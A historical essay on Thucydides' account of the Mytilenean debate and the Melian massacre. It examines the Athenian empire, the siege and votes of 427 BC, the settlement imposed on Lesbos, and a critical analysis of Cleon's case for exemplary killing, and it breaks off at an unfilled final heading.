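# The Mytilenean debate and the Athenian massacre at Melos: killing or sparing a defeated people

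## What was the Athenian empire, and how far can Thucydides' account be trusted?

The Mytilenean debate was an argument in the Athenian assembly in 427 BC over whether to kill a defeated population. Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, had rebelled against Athens and lost. The assembly voted to execute all the city's men and enslave the women and children, but the next day it voted again and let most of them live. Eleven years later Athens besieged the small island of Melos, and after the Melians surrendered, it killed the men and enslaved everyone else. Both episodes took place during the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC), which Athens eventually lost to Sparta. They are famous mainly because Thucydides, a contemporary, wrote out both sides' arguments at length in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated 1919). Those arguments are about how a rebellion harmed Athens and who in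 a rebel city was to blame for it, so they make little sense without some idea of how the empire worked.

### From alliance to empire

In 480–479 BC a coalition of Greek cities under Spartan command beat back a Persian invasion, and the war then moved to the Aegean. According to Thucydides, the islands and coastal cities there came to hate the Spartan commander, Pausanias, and in 478 they asked Athens to lead them instead. Herodotus, the historian of the Persian invasion, says the Athenians used Pausanias' behaviour as an excuse to take the command. The new league's stated aim was to take revenge on the Persian king by ravaging his territory. Some members sent ships and others paid money, which the Greeks called *phoros* and translators call tribute. The allies kept the treasury on the island of Delos and met there in a common council. Thucydides puts the first assessment at 460 talents,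 a figure that some historians find too high for so early a date.

Greeks counted public money in talents. A talent was a weight of silver, about 26 kilograms, equal to 60 minae or 6,000 drachmae. A rower in this period commonly earned a drachma a day. At that rate, one talent paid the two hundred men of a trireme, the standard warship, for a month.

The island of Naxos was the first member to try to leave. Athens besieged it and forced it back in, and later defeated other members that revolted. Thucydides blames the revolts on Athenian severity over arrears and missed service, but he also puts much of the blame for the allies' weakness on the allies themselves. Most of them disliked serving far from home and arranged to pay cash instead of providing ships. Athens spent the cash on its own navy. These cities were therefore funding the fleet that Athens would send against them if they rebelled,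 and those that did rebel had neither ships nor practice in war.

In 454 the Athenians moved the treasury from Delos to their own Acropolis, and about 450 the fighting with Persia stopped. Lambert (2017), in *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire*, treats the end of the fighting as a crucial point in the change from league to empire, because it removed the league's reason for existing. The cities kept paying tribute, however. Athens gave a sixtieth of each city's tribute to Athena and recorded these sums on a stone slab nearly four metres high, where visitors to the Acropolis could see who paid and how much. A city that paid tribute and had lost control of its foreign policy was a subject ally.

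By 431 the tribute came to about 600 talents a year, and another 6,000 talents of coined silver lay in reserve on the Acropolis. Thucydides takes these figures from a speech in which Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman, reassured the Athenians that they could afford a war. Six hundred talents would have paid the crews of fifty triremes all year round. Lambert points out that Pericles also advised the Athenians to keep the allies firmly under control. The money and the control were connected because Athens put down rebellions with a fleet, and the allies' money paid for much of it. A rebellion that spread would therefore have reduced Athens' means of suppressing it. Athens also had well over a hundred cities to watch and could not keep troops in all of them, so it had to rely in part on deterrence, preventing rebellion by making the allies expect to suffer for it.

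According to Thucydides, Sparta, unlike Athens, took no tribute from its allies and was content to see that friendly oligarchies governed them. He thought that the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta made the war inevitable, whatever grievances the two sides stated in public. Sparta had the best infantry in Greece and could march into Athenian farmland every summer, but Athens sat behind its walls and brought in food by sea. Sparta could not take the city, but it could hope to cut off the city's income if the subject allies rebelled.

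Many Greek cities were also divided between the people (the *demos*, the mass of ordinary citizens) and the few (the wealthy minority, or oligarchs). Once Athens and Sparta were at war, popular leaders tried to bring in the Athenians, and oligarchs the Spartans. In the worst cases, such as Corcyra, which Thucydides describes at length, the two parties massacred each other. So when a city left the Athenian side, it was often unclear whether the citizens as a whole had rebelled or only the men who governed them.

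### What set Mytilene and Melos apart

Neither Mytilene nor Melos was an ordinary subject ally. When Thucydides lists the Athenian side at the outbreak of war, he names only Chios, Lesbos and Corcyra as supplying ships. The rest gave infantry and money. The allies also differed in legal standing. In a later list, he separates the peoples who came as tribute-paying subjects from the Chians, who paid no tribute, brought ships and counted as independent. Mytilene, an oligarchy, had this better position until 428. The Athenians were angry in 427 partly because Mytilene had rebelled even though they had never reduced it to subjection.

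Melos was outside the empire. It lies in the Cyclades, the ring of islands around Delos, and in 431 every island in the group except Melos and neighbouring Thera was on the Athenian side. The Melians traced their descent from Spartan settlers. They stayed neutral at first, but Thucydides says they became openly hostile after the Athenians plundered their land.

An inscription complicates this picture. In 425/4 the Athenians decided that the tribute had become too small for the war and reassessed every city, ruling that none should pay less than before unless its land was too poor. The translation in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC*, gives a total of at least 1,460 talents, though the reading of the damaged figure is uncertain. It lists Melos at 15 talents, the same as Naxos and Andros. The editors note what the other large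 islands had paid in the 430s but give no earlier figure for Melos. The assessment doesn't prove that Melos paid, but it shows that the Athenians were demanding tribute from the island some nine years before the siege, which a reader who had only Thucydides would not know. As Lambert observes, Thucydides says little about tribute policy in these years, and inscriptions have to fill the gap.

### The assembly and its votes

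The assembly, which any adult male citizen could attend, decided the fate of Mytilene. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no part in it. Saxonhouse (2013), in *Athenian Democracy*, reports a calculation by the historian Mogens Hansen that the meeting place could hold at most 6,000 people in the fourth century, a third or a quarter of those entitled to come. Attendance in 427 is unknown. According to *Ariadne*, Cornell College's teaching resource on ancient Greece, a herald opened the debate by asking who wished to speak, and any citizen could answer, though practised speakers usually did.

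The citizens then voted by raising their hands. Scholars long assumed that somebody counted them, until Hansen (1977), in *How Did the Athenian Ecclesia Vote?*, argued that nobody did. Rhodes (1981), in *Notes on Voting in Athens*, accepted the argument and added to it. The presiding officers looked first at the hands in favour, then at those against, and judged which side had more. If people disputed the result, the only remedy was to vote again. The assembly used ballots only for the few kinds of business that required a quorum of 6,000, probably to check that enough people had come.

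Thucydides says the second vote on Mytilene was close, and retellings of the debate repeat this, but he had no tally to copy. He was reporting how the show of hands looked to him or to someone he asked, so we cannot know the margin. The vote was also public, so men chose to spare or kill the Mytileneans in front of their neighbours. Rhodes knew of no reference to secret voting anywhere in Greece before the end of the war.

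### Starving a city out

Greek armies of this period were bad at storming walls. The Peloponnesians who attacked Plataea, a small ally of Athens, in 429 built a siege mound, brought up battering rams and then tried to burn the town down. According to the passage reproduced in Livius' *Thucydides on the siege of Plataea*, they wanted to avoid the expense of a blockade. When everything had failed, they built a wall around the town, and then they had only to wait. Thucydides describes two lines of wall about sixteen feet apart, one facing the Plataeans and the other facing outward in case Athens sent help. Between the lines were huts for the guards, and there were towers at intervals of ten battlements. From a distance it looked like a single thick wall.

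To besiege a coastal city, the attacker also needed ships. According to Thucydides' *History*, the Athenians built walls on both landward sides of Potidaea, a rebel ally in the north, while their fleet closed the sea. The siege began in 432 and hunger ended it in the winter of 430/29, after reports of cannibalism inside the city. History of War's *Siege of Potidaia, 432-430/29 BC* puts the cost to Athens at 2,000 talents, more than three years of tribute from the whole empire. Plague also killed 1,050 of the 4,000 men in one relief force within about a month.

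After that expense, the Athenians economised at Mytilene. Thucydides says that they sent a thousand heavy infantrymen, who rowed their own ships, and built a single wall with forts at the strong points. He says they also raised 200 talents by taxing their own property for the first time.

A siege of this kind was slow, and the attackers spent money while the defenders ate their stores. Both sides would have done better if the city had surrendered in the first week, provided that the defenders could expect to survive surrendering. A city that held out until its food was gone had little left to bargain with and might have to surrender at discretion, meaning without agreed terms, which left the victor free to decide the fate of the defeated. The speakers in Thucydides disagree about how the victor should use that freedom, and whether the next city would hear of it and act differently.

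### Who wrote the speeches?

Thucydides was an Athenian general. After his command at Amphipolis, a northern city that Athens lost to the Spartans in 424, he spent twenty years in exile. He writes that he lived through the whole war, old enough to form judgements, and that exile gave him access to both sides, especially the Peloponnesians.

Thucydides was therefore better placed to report the Mytilenean debate than the talks at Melos. In 427 he could have been in the assembly and heard the debate, though he never says that he was. In 416 he was abroad. The talks at Melos were also private, because the Melian authorities would not let the Athenian envoys address the people and had them speak only to the magistrates and the ruling few. Not many men could have told Thucydides what was said, and most of the Melians among them probably died when the city fell. He also presents these talks as a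 dialogue, with the two sides answering each other point by point, a form he uses nowhere else at such length.

Thucydides explains his method in chapter 22 of his first book. He heard some speeches himself and learned of others from informants, but nobody could remember them word for word. So he made his speakers say "what was in my opinion demanded of them by the various occasions", while keeping as close as he could to "the general sense of what they really said". These aims can conflict, because a speaker may not have said what Thucydides thought the occasion demanded, and he never marks which parts of a speech rest on his own judgment and which on what was reported. He says he held his account of events to a stricter standard, comparing eyewitnesses, who disagreed, and testing what they told him. His accounts of the sieges, votes and killings are therefore better supported than his versions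 of the speeches.

Scholars have argued about chapter 22 for generations. Luginbill (2006), in *The Thucydidean Element in the Speeches of the Mytilenaean Debate*, describes one camp that reads the speeches as essentially Thucydides' own compositions and another that reads them as accurate summaries, though many in each camp concede something to the other. Luginbill proposes separating two layers in the speeches. In the first, Cleon, who wanted the Mytileneans dead, argues that they deserve it and that their death will be an example to the other allies. Diodotus, who wanted most of them spared, replies that the killing would cost Athens the goodwill of the popular parties. Neither argument is surprising, and Luginbill sees little reason to doubt that someone made both of them on the day. The second layer is a theory of human nature, of how hope and fear drive people into error. Luginbill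 assigns it to Thucydides alone, because both opponents reason from it, it recurs throughout the narrative, and he thinks no Athenian crowd would have sat through so much of it.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because the assembly speeches that survive for comparison, chiefly those of Demosthenes, come from two or three generations later, and none from the 420s survives outside Thucydides. Fashionable teachers in Athens at the time did argue in general terms about nature and law. The overlap with the narrative is harder to explain away, so Luginbill is probably right about much of the psychology. Others doubt that anyone can separate report from reconstruction in the speeches. *The Mytilene Debate (2002)*, a study of the rhetoric, quotes one commentator's regret that the two are usually impossible to tell apart.

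The same study records general agreement that Thucydides sides with Diodotus. Thucydides introduces Cleon as the most violent man in Athens, but his dislike does not seem to have led him to give Cleon a feeble case. The speech contains real arguments, and Luginbill cites the view that much of it matches what Thucydides himself believed.

We can most safely read the speeches as evidence of the strong arguments a well-informed contemporary thought could be made for killing or for sparing. That is enough for judging them, because whether a massacre frightens other cities into obedience does not depend on whether Cleon used these words. The speeches are much less useful for explaining why the assembly voted as it did. Thucydides mentions that many people spoke on the second day but reports only two of them, so if someone simply pleaded for pity, the plea is lost. He was also still writing after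 404, when he knew that Athens had lost the war and its empire. When a speaker at Melos warns the Athenians about the end of their own power, the warning may come from Thucydides' hindsight.

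## What happened at Mytilene between the revolt and the second vote?

### The revolt and the reasons the Mytileneans gave

The rulers of Mytilene had wanted to leave the Athenian alliance even before the war, but Sparta would not take them in. By 428 BC they were preparing to leave anyway. Thucydides says they were building ships, walls and harbour moles, and waiting for archers and grain from the Black Sea. They were also trying to bring the other cities of Lesbos under their rule. Methymna, a democracy in the north of the island, resisted and told the Athenians about the preparations. The people of the nearby island of Tenedos also informed them, as did some citizens of Mytilene who looked after Athenian interests there and had fallen out with their government.

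The Athenians did not want to believe that Mytilene was planning to revolt. They were already facing the plague and a war, and Lesbos had a fleet and untouched resources. They sent envoys to ask Mytilene to give up the union of the island, and when that failed they sent forty warships, hoping to surprise the city during a festival of Apollo, when the whole population would be outside the walls. If the surprise failed, the generals were to demand that Mytilene hand over its fleet and demolish its walls. But a man crossed from Athens to Euboea, found a merchant ship about to sail, and reached Mytilene on the third day with a warning. The Mytileneans stayed in the city and barricaded the unfinished stretches of wall. They refused the Athenian demand, lost a brief fight outside the harbour and asked for an armistice. During the armistice they sent one embassy to Athens to protest their innocence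 and another, secretly, to Sparta.

The embassy to Athens achieved nothing. The other spoke to the Spartans and their allies at Olympia, after that summer's games. According to the speech in Thucydides, the Mytileneans had joined Athens to free the Greeks from Persia, then watched it subdue one ally after another until only they and the Chians still supplied ships as independent states. They expected to be next. They thought Athens had left them alone so far because willing allies made its campaigns look just, and because it could use the strong allies to subdue the weak, leaving the strong until last, when nobody could help them. Athens had also worried that their fleet might join another power, and they had taken care to flatter the Athenian people and its leaders. They did not expect any of this to protect them much longer. The envoys said the only sure basis of an alliance was "for each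 party to be equally afraid of the other", but Athens was growing stronger while Mytilene grew more isolated.

Political scientists would call this a commitment problem, in which people doubt a promise or threat because its maker will later have no reason to follow through. Athens could have sworn to respect Mytilene's independence, but nobody could have held it to the oath if it had beaten Sparta. The envoys concluded that because Athens could attack whenever it liked, they were entitled to choose when to defend themselves, even if that meant striking first.

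Rubinstein (2026), in *Collective Guilt and Collective Punishment, Individual Responsibility, and Obedience to The Laws*, points out that the Mytilenean envoys at Olympia do not name any wrong that Athens had done to Mytilene itself. They also leave out the plan to unite Lesbos, although Athens sent its fleet only after Mytilene had refused to abandon that plan. Their fear of Athens was reasonable, given what had happened to the other allies, but the envoys also had ambitions of their own and were asking for military help.

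They also told the Spartans that Athens lived on its allies' money, so the war would be decided in the places that paid tribute and not in Attica, the territory around Athens. If the revolt failed, they warned, Athens would add the resources of Lesbos to its own and treat the Mytileneans worse than the allies it had already subdued.

### The siege, and how the people ended it

The Spartans accepted Lesbos as an ally and summoned their other allies for a second invasion of Attica that summer. They began building machinery to haul ships across the Isthmus of Corinth, but the allies were slow to come because they were busy with the harvest and tired of campaigning. The envoys had said that Athens was too exhausted to man another fleet. To prove them wrong, the Athenians manned a hundred ships with citizens and resident foreigners, exempting only the two richest classes, and raided the Peloponnesian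 coast wherever they pleased. The Spartans decided that the Lesbians had misled them and went home, but they started preparing forty ships for Lesbos under an admiral named Alcidas.

The Athenians blockaded Mytilene's two harbours but at first held little land beyond the area around their camps. The Mytileneans could still move through the countryside, and they attacked Methymna without success. In the autumn the general Paches arrived with a thousand infantrymen, who built a siege wall. By winter the Athenians had shut the city in by land as well as by sea.

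Towards the end of that winter a Spartan named Salaethus slipped into Mytilene along the bed of a stream, where he could get past the wall. He told the authorities that the forty ships were coming and that the Peloponnesians would invade Attica at the same time. The army did invade, and stayed in Attica waiting for good news from Lesbos until it ran out of food. Alcidas meanwhile dawdled on his way round the Peloponnese.

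By the summer of 427 Mytilene had run out of food, and Salaethus himself had stopped expecting the fleet. To prepare an attack on the besiegers, he gave the ordinary citizens, who had so far fought as light troops, the shields, spears and breastplates of heavy infantry. Thucydides says that once the people had these weapons, they stopped obeying orders. They gathered in groups and told the wealthy to bring out whatever food there was and share it among everyone, or they would come to terms with the Athenians themselves and hand over the city. The men in power could not stop them and saw that they would be in danger if the people made an agreement without them, so they joined in making one.

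The agreement with Paches had four terms:

- The Athenian state could decide the fate of the Mytileneans as it pleased.
- The Athenian army would enter the city.
- The Mytileneans could send an embassy to Athens to plead their case.
- Until the embassy returned, Paches would not imprison, enslave or kill any Mytilenean.

The Mytileneans surrendered unconditionally, except that Paches had to wait before deciding their fate. The assembly could still do whatever it liked with them, but the delay was useful because it put their envoys in Athens when they could help.

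Speakers in the assembly disputed whether the people of Mytilene had acted out of friendship for Athens. Thucydides' narrative only weakly supports the idea. The people asked for food first and threatened to surrender only if they did not get it, and early in the revolt the Mytileneans had marched out in full force against the Athenian camp. Rubinstein, however, points out how little choice these men had. The constitution probably shut most of them out of the decision to revolt, and without heavy arms they could hardly have resisted the men who made it. A citizen who went over to the besiegers would have been a traitor in his own city, but if he stayed and obeyed, he was helping to break a treaty that the city had sworn to keep. The people's behaviour during the siege would have looked much the same whether they were loyal to Athens or merely hungry.

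The men who had dealt most closely with Sparta did not trust the agreement, and when the Athenian army marched in they took refuge at the altars. Paches persuaded them to leave by promising not to harm them. He did not harm them himself, but lodged them on Tenedos until Athens decided what to do with them.

Alcidas reached the coast opposite about seven days after the city fell. One of his officers, Teutiaplus of Elis, urged him to sail on Mytilene at once, arguing that men who have just taken a city are careless. Alcidas refused and soon fled for home. If the Mytileneans had held out for another week, they would have seen the fleet, but Alcidas was so anxious to avoid a battle that he might not have helped them much.

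### Two votes in two days

Paches took the other rebel towns on Lesbos and found Salaethus hiding in Mytilene. Thucydides says Paches sent him to Athens with the men from Tenedos and anyone else he thought had a part in the revolt. The Athenians killed Salaethus immediately, although he offered to have the siege of Plataea lifted in return for his life.

The assembly then voted in anger to kill the Mytilenean prisoners in Athens and every other grown man of Mytilene, and to enslave the women and children. The Athenians resented the revolt of such a privileged ally, but they were angriest that a Peloponnesian fleet had dared to cross to Ionia, the Greek coast of Asia Minor, which they took as proof of a long-planned conspiracy. Alcidas's late arrival had therefore done the Mytileneans more harm than if he had never come. A trireme left with orders for Paches to carry out the decree at once.

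By the next day many Athenians regretted the vote. They thought it savage to destroy a whole city instead of only the guilty. The Mytilenean envoys and their Athenian supporters noticed this and asked the officials to put the question to the vote again. The officials readily agreed because they could see that most citizens wanted another chance to decide.

Rubinstein thinks the Athenians were divided over whether it was just and proportionate to punish the entire citizen body, not over massacre as such. She notes that Thucydides mentions earlier Athenian treatment of captured towns, at Eion and Chaeronea, without any hint that it troubled anyone, and that in a dialogue by Xenophon, Socrates gets his companion to agree that a general may justly enslave an unjust enemy city. These parallels are good evidence about enslavement but weaker evidence about killing, because Thucydides does not report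 a general execution at either town. Still, the regret he describes concerns the innocent, so the Athenians could feel it and still kill anyone they considered guilty.

Several people spoke at the second meeting. Cleon, who had carried the first decree, defended it as just and useful, and Diodotus opposed it as bad for Athens. According to Thucydides, Diodotus proposed that the Athenians judge at leisure the men Paches had sent to Athens and let the rest live in peace. The show of hands was nearly equal, but Diodotus's motion passed.

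By then the first ship had a lead of about a day and a night. The Mytilenean envoys gave the second ship's crew wine and barley and promised them a large reward if they arrived in time. The men ate barley kneaded with wine and oil as they rowed, and took turns sleeping. They met no headwind, and Thucydides says the first crew had not hurried on such a horrible errand. The first ship still arrived before them, and Paches had read the decree and was about to carry it out when the second ship came in.

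### What the Athenians did instead

After the second vote, Cleon moved to execute the men already in Athens, and the assembly agreed. According to Thucydides, the Athenians killed slightly more than a thousand of them. Some scholars think that a copyist corrupted the numeral and that the true figure was far lower, perhaps thirty, since the men who fled to the altars can hardly have numbered a thousand. Against this, Gallego (2022), in *La cleruquía ateniense en Lesbos*, quotes the historian John Wilson, who observed that Paches also sent anyone else he held responsible, which was a loose standard.

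If the figure is right, the Athenians would have killed a fifth of Mytilene's adult male citizens, based on an estimate of about 5,000 cited by Rubinstein. Rubinstein suggests that the dead may have been all the men wealthy enough to take part in politics, while Gallego thinks some may have come from the smaller rebel towns. No one knows what kind of hearing they had. Diodotus had asked for a judgment, but the Greek verb can mean either a trial in court or a vote of the assembly, and Thucydides records only Cleon's motion. Rubinstein thinks the Athenians may have heard a single defence for the whole group, or asked each man in turn what he had done to help Athens.

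The Athenians also pulled down Mytilene's walls, took its fleet and annexed the towns it had controlled on the mainland. They had now removed nearly everything that had made the city an independent ally. They did not make Lesbos pay tribute. Instead they divided the land of the whole island, apart from Methymna's, into 3,000 lots, set aside 300 for the gods and assigned the other 2,700 to Athenian citizens by lottery. The Lesbians went on farming the land and paid the new owners a rent of two minae a year for each lot:

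2,700 lots × 2 minae = 5,400 minae

5,400 minae ÷ 60 = 90 talents a year

Gallego also counts the sacred lots and arrives at 100 talents. Even the lower figure is three times the 30 talents that Thasos and Aegina, two of the heaviest payers, had each been sending in tribute. In a little over two years the rents would have equalled the 200 talents that the Athenians had raised from their own property during the siege, though the rents went to individual citizens, not the treasury. Two minae are 200 drachmae, or 200 days' pay for a rower. Gallego takes this to be roughly the income of a man who could afford to serve as a heavy infantryman, so a poor Athenian who drew a lot rose in standing. Historians disagree about whether the new owners lived on Lesbos or stayed in Athens. Gallego argues that some must have been on the island, if only to collect the rent and watch for another revolt.

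Historians disagree about which Lesbians lost their land. Several think the Athenians confiscated only the estates of the rich, which would mean that the rich owned most of the good land. Gallego finds it more likely that the Athenians divided the farmland already in use, whoever owned it, and turned the previous owners into tenants. Thucydides' wording supports Gallego, because he exempts only the Methymnaeans. If Gallego is right, the ordinary citizens whom the assembly had spared also lost ownership of their farms. He estimates that each lot had about ten hectares of planted land, twice the size of a typical infantryman's farm, and that the rent would have taken about half the produce. He admits that the evidence is too thin for a firm figure.

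A damaged inscription records that the Athenians later gave the Mytileneans back their land and autonomy. Scholars have dated the inscription anywhere from 427/6 to 412, when Mytilene revolted again, so the Lesbians may have paid the rent for barely a year or as many as fifteen.

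## Why did Cleon want the men killed, and does his argument hold?

Cleon, the son of a wealthy tanner, came from outside the families that had usually led Athens. McDonagh (2013) points out in *Thucydides' Mytilenean Debate* that half of Cleon's speech defending his decree is about speech-making rather than Mytilene. Cleon scolds the citizens for treating debates as a show and suggests that anyone who speaks for the Mytileneans must be either displaying his cleverness or taking bribes. Three years later, in Aristophanes' comedy *Knights*, Cleon himself is accused of taking a bribe from the Mytileneans, as Foster (2017) notes in *Aristophanes' Cleon and Post-Peloponnesian War Athenians*.

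### The steps of the argument

The speech fills chapters 37 to 40 of the third book of Thucydides. Cleon does not set his reasoning out in order, but it comes to this:

1. The allies obey Athens because it is stronger than they are, not because they wish it well.
2. A city that keeps changing its decisions loses its authority, so the assembly should stand by what it has decided.
3. Mytilene had walls, a fleet and its independence. Nobody oppressed it or forced it to revolt, so it attacked Athens by choice.
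4. The people joined in the attack with the few, so they share the guilt.
5. If allies who chose to revolt suffer no more than allies whom the enemy forced into it, every ally will revolt on a slight pretext, because success brings freedom and failure costs little.
6. Athens loses by every revolt, even one that it puts down.
7. The Athenians should therefore kill the men of Mytilene and let the other allies know that the price of revolt is death.

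Cleon argues for exemplary killing, which means killing one group to deter others from doing the same as it did. He also argues that the Mytileneans deserve to die, and that it is dangerous to leave an enemy alive. All three arguments support the same decree, but they are separate. If the Athenians could have killed the Mytileneans without any other ally finding out, the killing would have deterred nobody, but the Mytileneans would have deserved it just as much or as little, and any survivors would have been just as dangerous.

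McDonagh finds deterrence only in the last two sections of chapter 39, and nearly everything else Cleon says about Mytilene concerns justice. Andrews (2000), in *Cleon's hidden appeals (Thucydides 3.37–40)*, cites the observation that no other Athenian speaker in Thucydides insists on justice as much as Cleon does.

### The best case for Cleon

Others shared Cleon's view that the allies obeyed out of fear. Pericles, too, had compared the empire to a tyranny. The Mytilenean envoys at Olympia had described their alliance with Athens similarly, saying that whichever side first hoped to get away with breaking faith was certain to do so. They also promised the Spartans that helping Mytilene would encourage other allies to come over, so the rebels themselves expected a successful revolt to spread.

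The war had also made revolt less risky. An ally thinking of leaving had to consider how likely it was to fail and how much it would suffer if it did. In peacetime Athens could send as many ships as it needed, and failure was nearly certain. Now the Athenians had crews committed elsewhere, and a Spartan fleet had crossed the Aegean, however timidly. Athens could not quickly restore the old odds, but it could punish failed revolts more harshly.

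They also had good reason to dread another long siege. According to Thucydides, three thousand heavy infantrymen stayed at Potidaea to the end, and each drew two drachmae a day, one for himself and one for his servant:

3,000 men × 2 drachmae = 6,000 drachmae = 1 talent a day

Including the ships, the whole siege cost about 2,000 talents, more than Athenian landowners could have drawn from Lesbos in twenty years at 90 talents a year. If killing the Mytileneans had prevented even one more siege on that scale, Athens might have saved money overall, even if the land of Lesbos lay empty.

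Cleon's insistence on keeping to the decree also makes more sense in this light. Once a city has surrendered, the victor usually gains more by letting its people work and pay than by killing them. The allies could see this, so they had reason to doubt that Athens would carry out a massacre. This is the commitment problem again, with a threat instead of a promise. Cleon's remedy is to act before the anger fades. Luginbill observes that near the end of the speech Cleon practically equates the Athenians' anger with their judgment, urging them to hold to what they thought at the moment of suffering. This is incitement, but angry people do carry out threats that calm people would drop, and an ally who knew that the Athenians behaved like this would think harder before revolting.

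But Athens had made no threat that cancelling the decree would undermine. The decree was a day old, the men it condemned had not heard of it, and no ally had decided to stay loyal because of it. Cleon speaks as if the assembly were about to overturn a law, and says that bad laws that stand are better than good ones without authority. McDonagh, following the classicist Colin Macleod, calls this an equivocation, because the Athenians already distinguished a standing law from a decree about a particular case. The reversal may still have made Athens look irresolute to allies who heard about both votes. But a city can gain a reputation for consistency by keeping any rule, including a lenient one.

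### Equal punishment for unequal guilt

Cleon's most persuasive argument is that allies who revolt by choice should suffer more than allies who had no choice. He is asking for a penalty that grows with the offence or with delay, so that rebels are always better off stopping early. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

His own proposal lacks this feature. In the 1919 translation of Thucydides, he ends by asking the Athenians to warn their allies that "whoever revolts shall be punished with death". That would include cities the Spartans had forced to revolt, though he had said he could make allowance for those. The decree also treats everyone inside Mytilene alike. If the men who planned a revolt and the men who merely lived in the city will all die, an ordinary citizen of the next rebel city gains nothing by holding back or opening the gates. As Diodotus pointed out, he might as well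 fight beside the oligarchs.

Cleon also fails to show that the penalty had to be death. He talks as if the only alternative were to let the Mytileneans off lightly, but the Athenians had plenty of penalties in between. An independent ally had more to lose than one that already paid tribute, so losing its ships, walls and self-government alone would have hurt Mytilene more than the same treatment hurt most rebels. The Athenians did all this, executed the men they held responsible, and took most of the island's land. An ally who saw this could hardly have concluded that a failed revolt would be punished lightly.

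Cleon would answer that the people were guilty too. He says that they all attacked Athens together, and that they could have come over to the Athenians and regained their city, but thought it safer to join the few. He leaves out that the people had no heavy arms until Salaethus handed them out, and that they forced the surrender soon afterwards. His explanation also weakens his case, because if the people joined the few for safety, they look a good deal like the unwilling rebels he was prepared to excuse.

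This doesn't make them friends of Athens. McDonagh presumes, reasonably, that they would have gone on supporting the revolt if the rich had shared the grain. But Cleon's argument requires the people to be as guilty as the men who had negotiated with Sparta and planned the war, and nothing in Thucydides' narrative supports that. Neither speaker offers much evidence on the point. Luginbill notes how little concrete detail either speech contains, and McDonagh compares the two speeches to the practice speeches of Antiphon, an Athenian speechwriter, in which the two sides argue about whether to punish a man whose javelin killed a boy, not about who threw it. At Mytilene, however, the facts were in dispute, and thousands of lives depended on them.

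### Would the example have worked?

Cleon admits that the Mytileneans had seen Athens subdue other rebels and had taken no warning from it. He blames their privileges, which he thinks made them arrogant. If he is right, examples are least likely to deter prosperous and confident cities, whose revolts Athens had most reason to fear. By this date, as Andrews notes, only Mytilene and Chios still had both a navy and walls, so once Mytilene had fallen, Chios was the only ally left that fitted Cleon's description of a privileged city with no excuse. Most of the others were subject allies, which could more easily plead, if they revolted, that they found the empire unbearable.

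The Mytileneans' speech at Olympia suggests another difficulty with Cleon's argument. They revolted even though they expected harsh treatment if they failed, because they feared losing their independence anyway. A heavier penalty has less effect on people who expect to suffer something nearly as bad by doing nothing. Killing the Mytileneans would have made other allies more afraid to revolt, but it might also have given them more reason to fear depending on Athens.

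Luginbill compares Cleon's view with what Thucydides says in his own voice about the northern allies who went over to the Spartan general Brasidas in 424. Fear had restrained them until Brasidas' successes made Athens look weak, and then they believed what they wanted. So Cleon was right that fear kept allies obedient, but he was too confident that Athens could control that fear by punishing rebels severely, because a city that expects to win does not think much about the penalty for losing.

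Cleon also says that when Athens puts down a revolt, it gets a ruined town that can no longer pay the revenue on which Athenian strength depends. He means this as a reason to prevent revolts, but it is also a reason not to kill the men. The damage from a siege depends largely on how long the city holds out, and men who will be killed whatever they do have no incentive to surrender. At Mytilene, the Athenians would have killed the men who worked much of the land. They could have sent settlers to farm it, but the owners of the 2,700 lots drew their rents from Lesbians who were still alive.

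Killing rebels as an example therefore benefits Athens only if the revolts it prevents would have done more harm than the extra resistance it causes in the revolts that still happen and the loss of revenue from the dead combined. Cleon considers only the revolts it would prevent.

### What did the Mytileneans deserve?

Most editors think Cleon asks the Athenians to give the Mytileneans the penalty that the Mytileneans would have inflicted on Athens. The Greek is disputed, though, and the 1919 translation has him ask for the penalty that the assembly had already voted. Either way, he goes on to ask the citizens to imagine what the rebels would probably have done to them if the revolt had succeeded.

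Cleon offers no evidence that the Mytileneans would have massacred anyone. They wanted to leave the alliance, dominate Lesbos and help Sparta win the war. Foster thinks Cleon exaggerates their ambitions to bring back the anger of the previous day. Andrews shows that Cleon rouses this anger by presenting Mytilene's walls and ships as honours that Athens had conferred, which makes the revolt an insult from a favoured friend. According to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, such an insult is especially likely to provoke anger. Mytilene's envoys at Olympia had attributed the same privileges to Athenian convenience and caution.

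Cleon then undercuts his own appeal to justice. He says that if the Mytileneans were right to rebel, the Athenians must be wrong to rule. But if the Athenians mean to rule anyway, they must punish the Mytileneans as Athenian interests require, even if that is unfair. He may have said this to win over citizens who had doubts about the empire. But if fairness doesn't matter, the Mytileneans' guilt doesn't either, and his argument that they deserve punishment becomes irrelevant.

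### The danger of a surviving enemy

Cleon says that people who wrong someone without cause generally try to destroy him completely, because they see the danger of leaving him alive. He argues that a man who escapes after suffering a needless injury is more dangerous than an ordinary enemy, who expects both sides to do harm.

In this passage the wrongdoers are the Mytileneans and the injured survivor is Athens. Cleon is explaining why Mytilene would have shown no mercy if it had won. Luginbill thinks Cleon is also warning that Mytilene would become a more dangerous enemy if spared. Just before this, Cleon does say that the Mytileneans will stay as hostile as ever, so mercy would be wasted on them.

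The general argument is that a victor who has given people strong reasons to hate him is safer if they are dead. This does not depend on what third parties learn from the killing or on whether the victims are guilty. It may apply most strongly to innocent people, since they have the most to resent. For the defeated, it is in one way a worse argument than deterrence. A victor who wants to deter others has some reason to treat people better when they surrender early or refuse to join a revolt, but one who simply fears survivors may not be reassured by anything they do.

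The strength of this argument depends on what the survivors can do. Without its fleet, its walls and its leading men, Mytilene could not threaten Athens on its own. It did revolt again in 412, as Cleon's supporters could have pointed out, but by then fifteen years had passed, Athens was much weaker, and the people of Mytilene had lost a great deal to Athens.

It is also hard to know where the killing should stop. Cleon's decree would have left the women and children alive as slaves, and any Mytileneans who were abroad would have had a new reason for revenge. Citizens of other allied cities might have decided to strike before their turn came, as the Mytileneans had. The more sensible lesson from Cleon's principle is to avoid injuring people needlessly. By his reasoning, the settlement the Athenians eventually chose was risky, because it took the survivors' land and left them there to farm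 it for others.

### Was Thucydides fair to Cleon?

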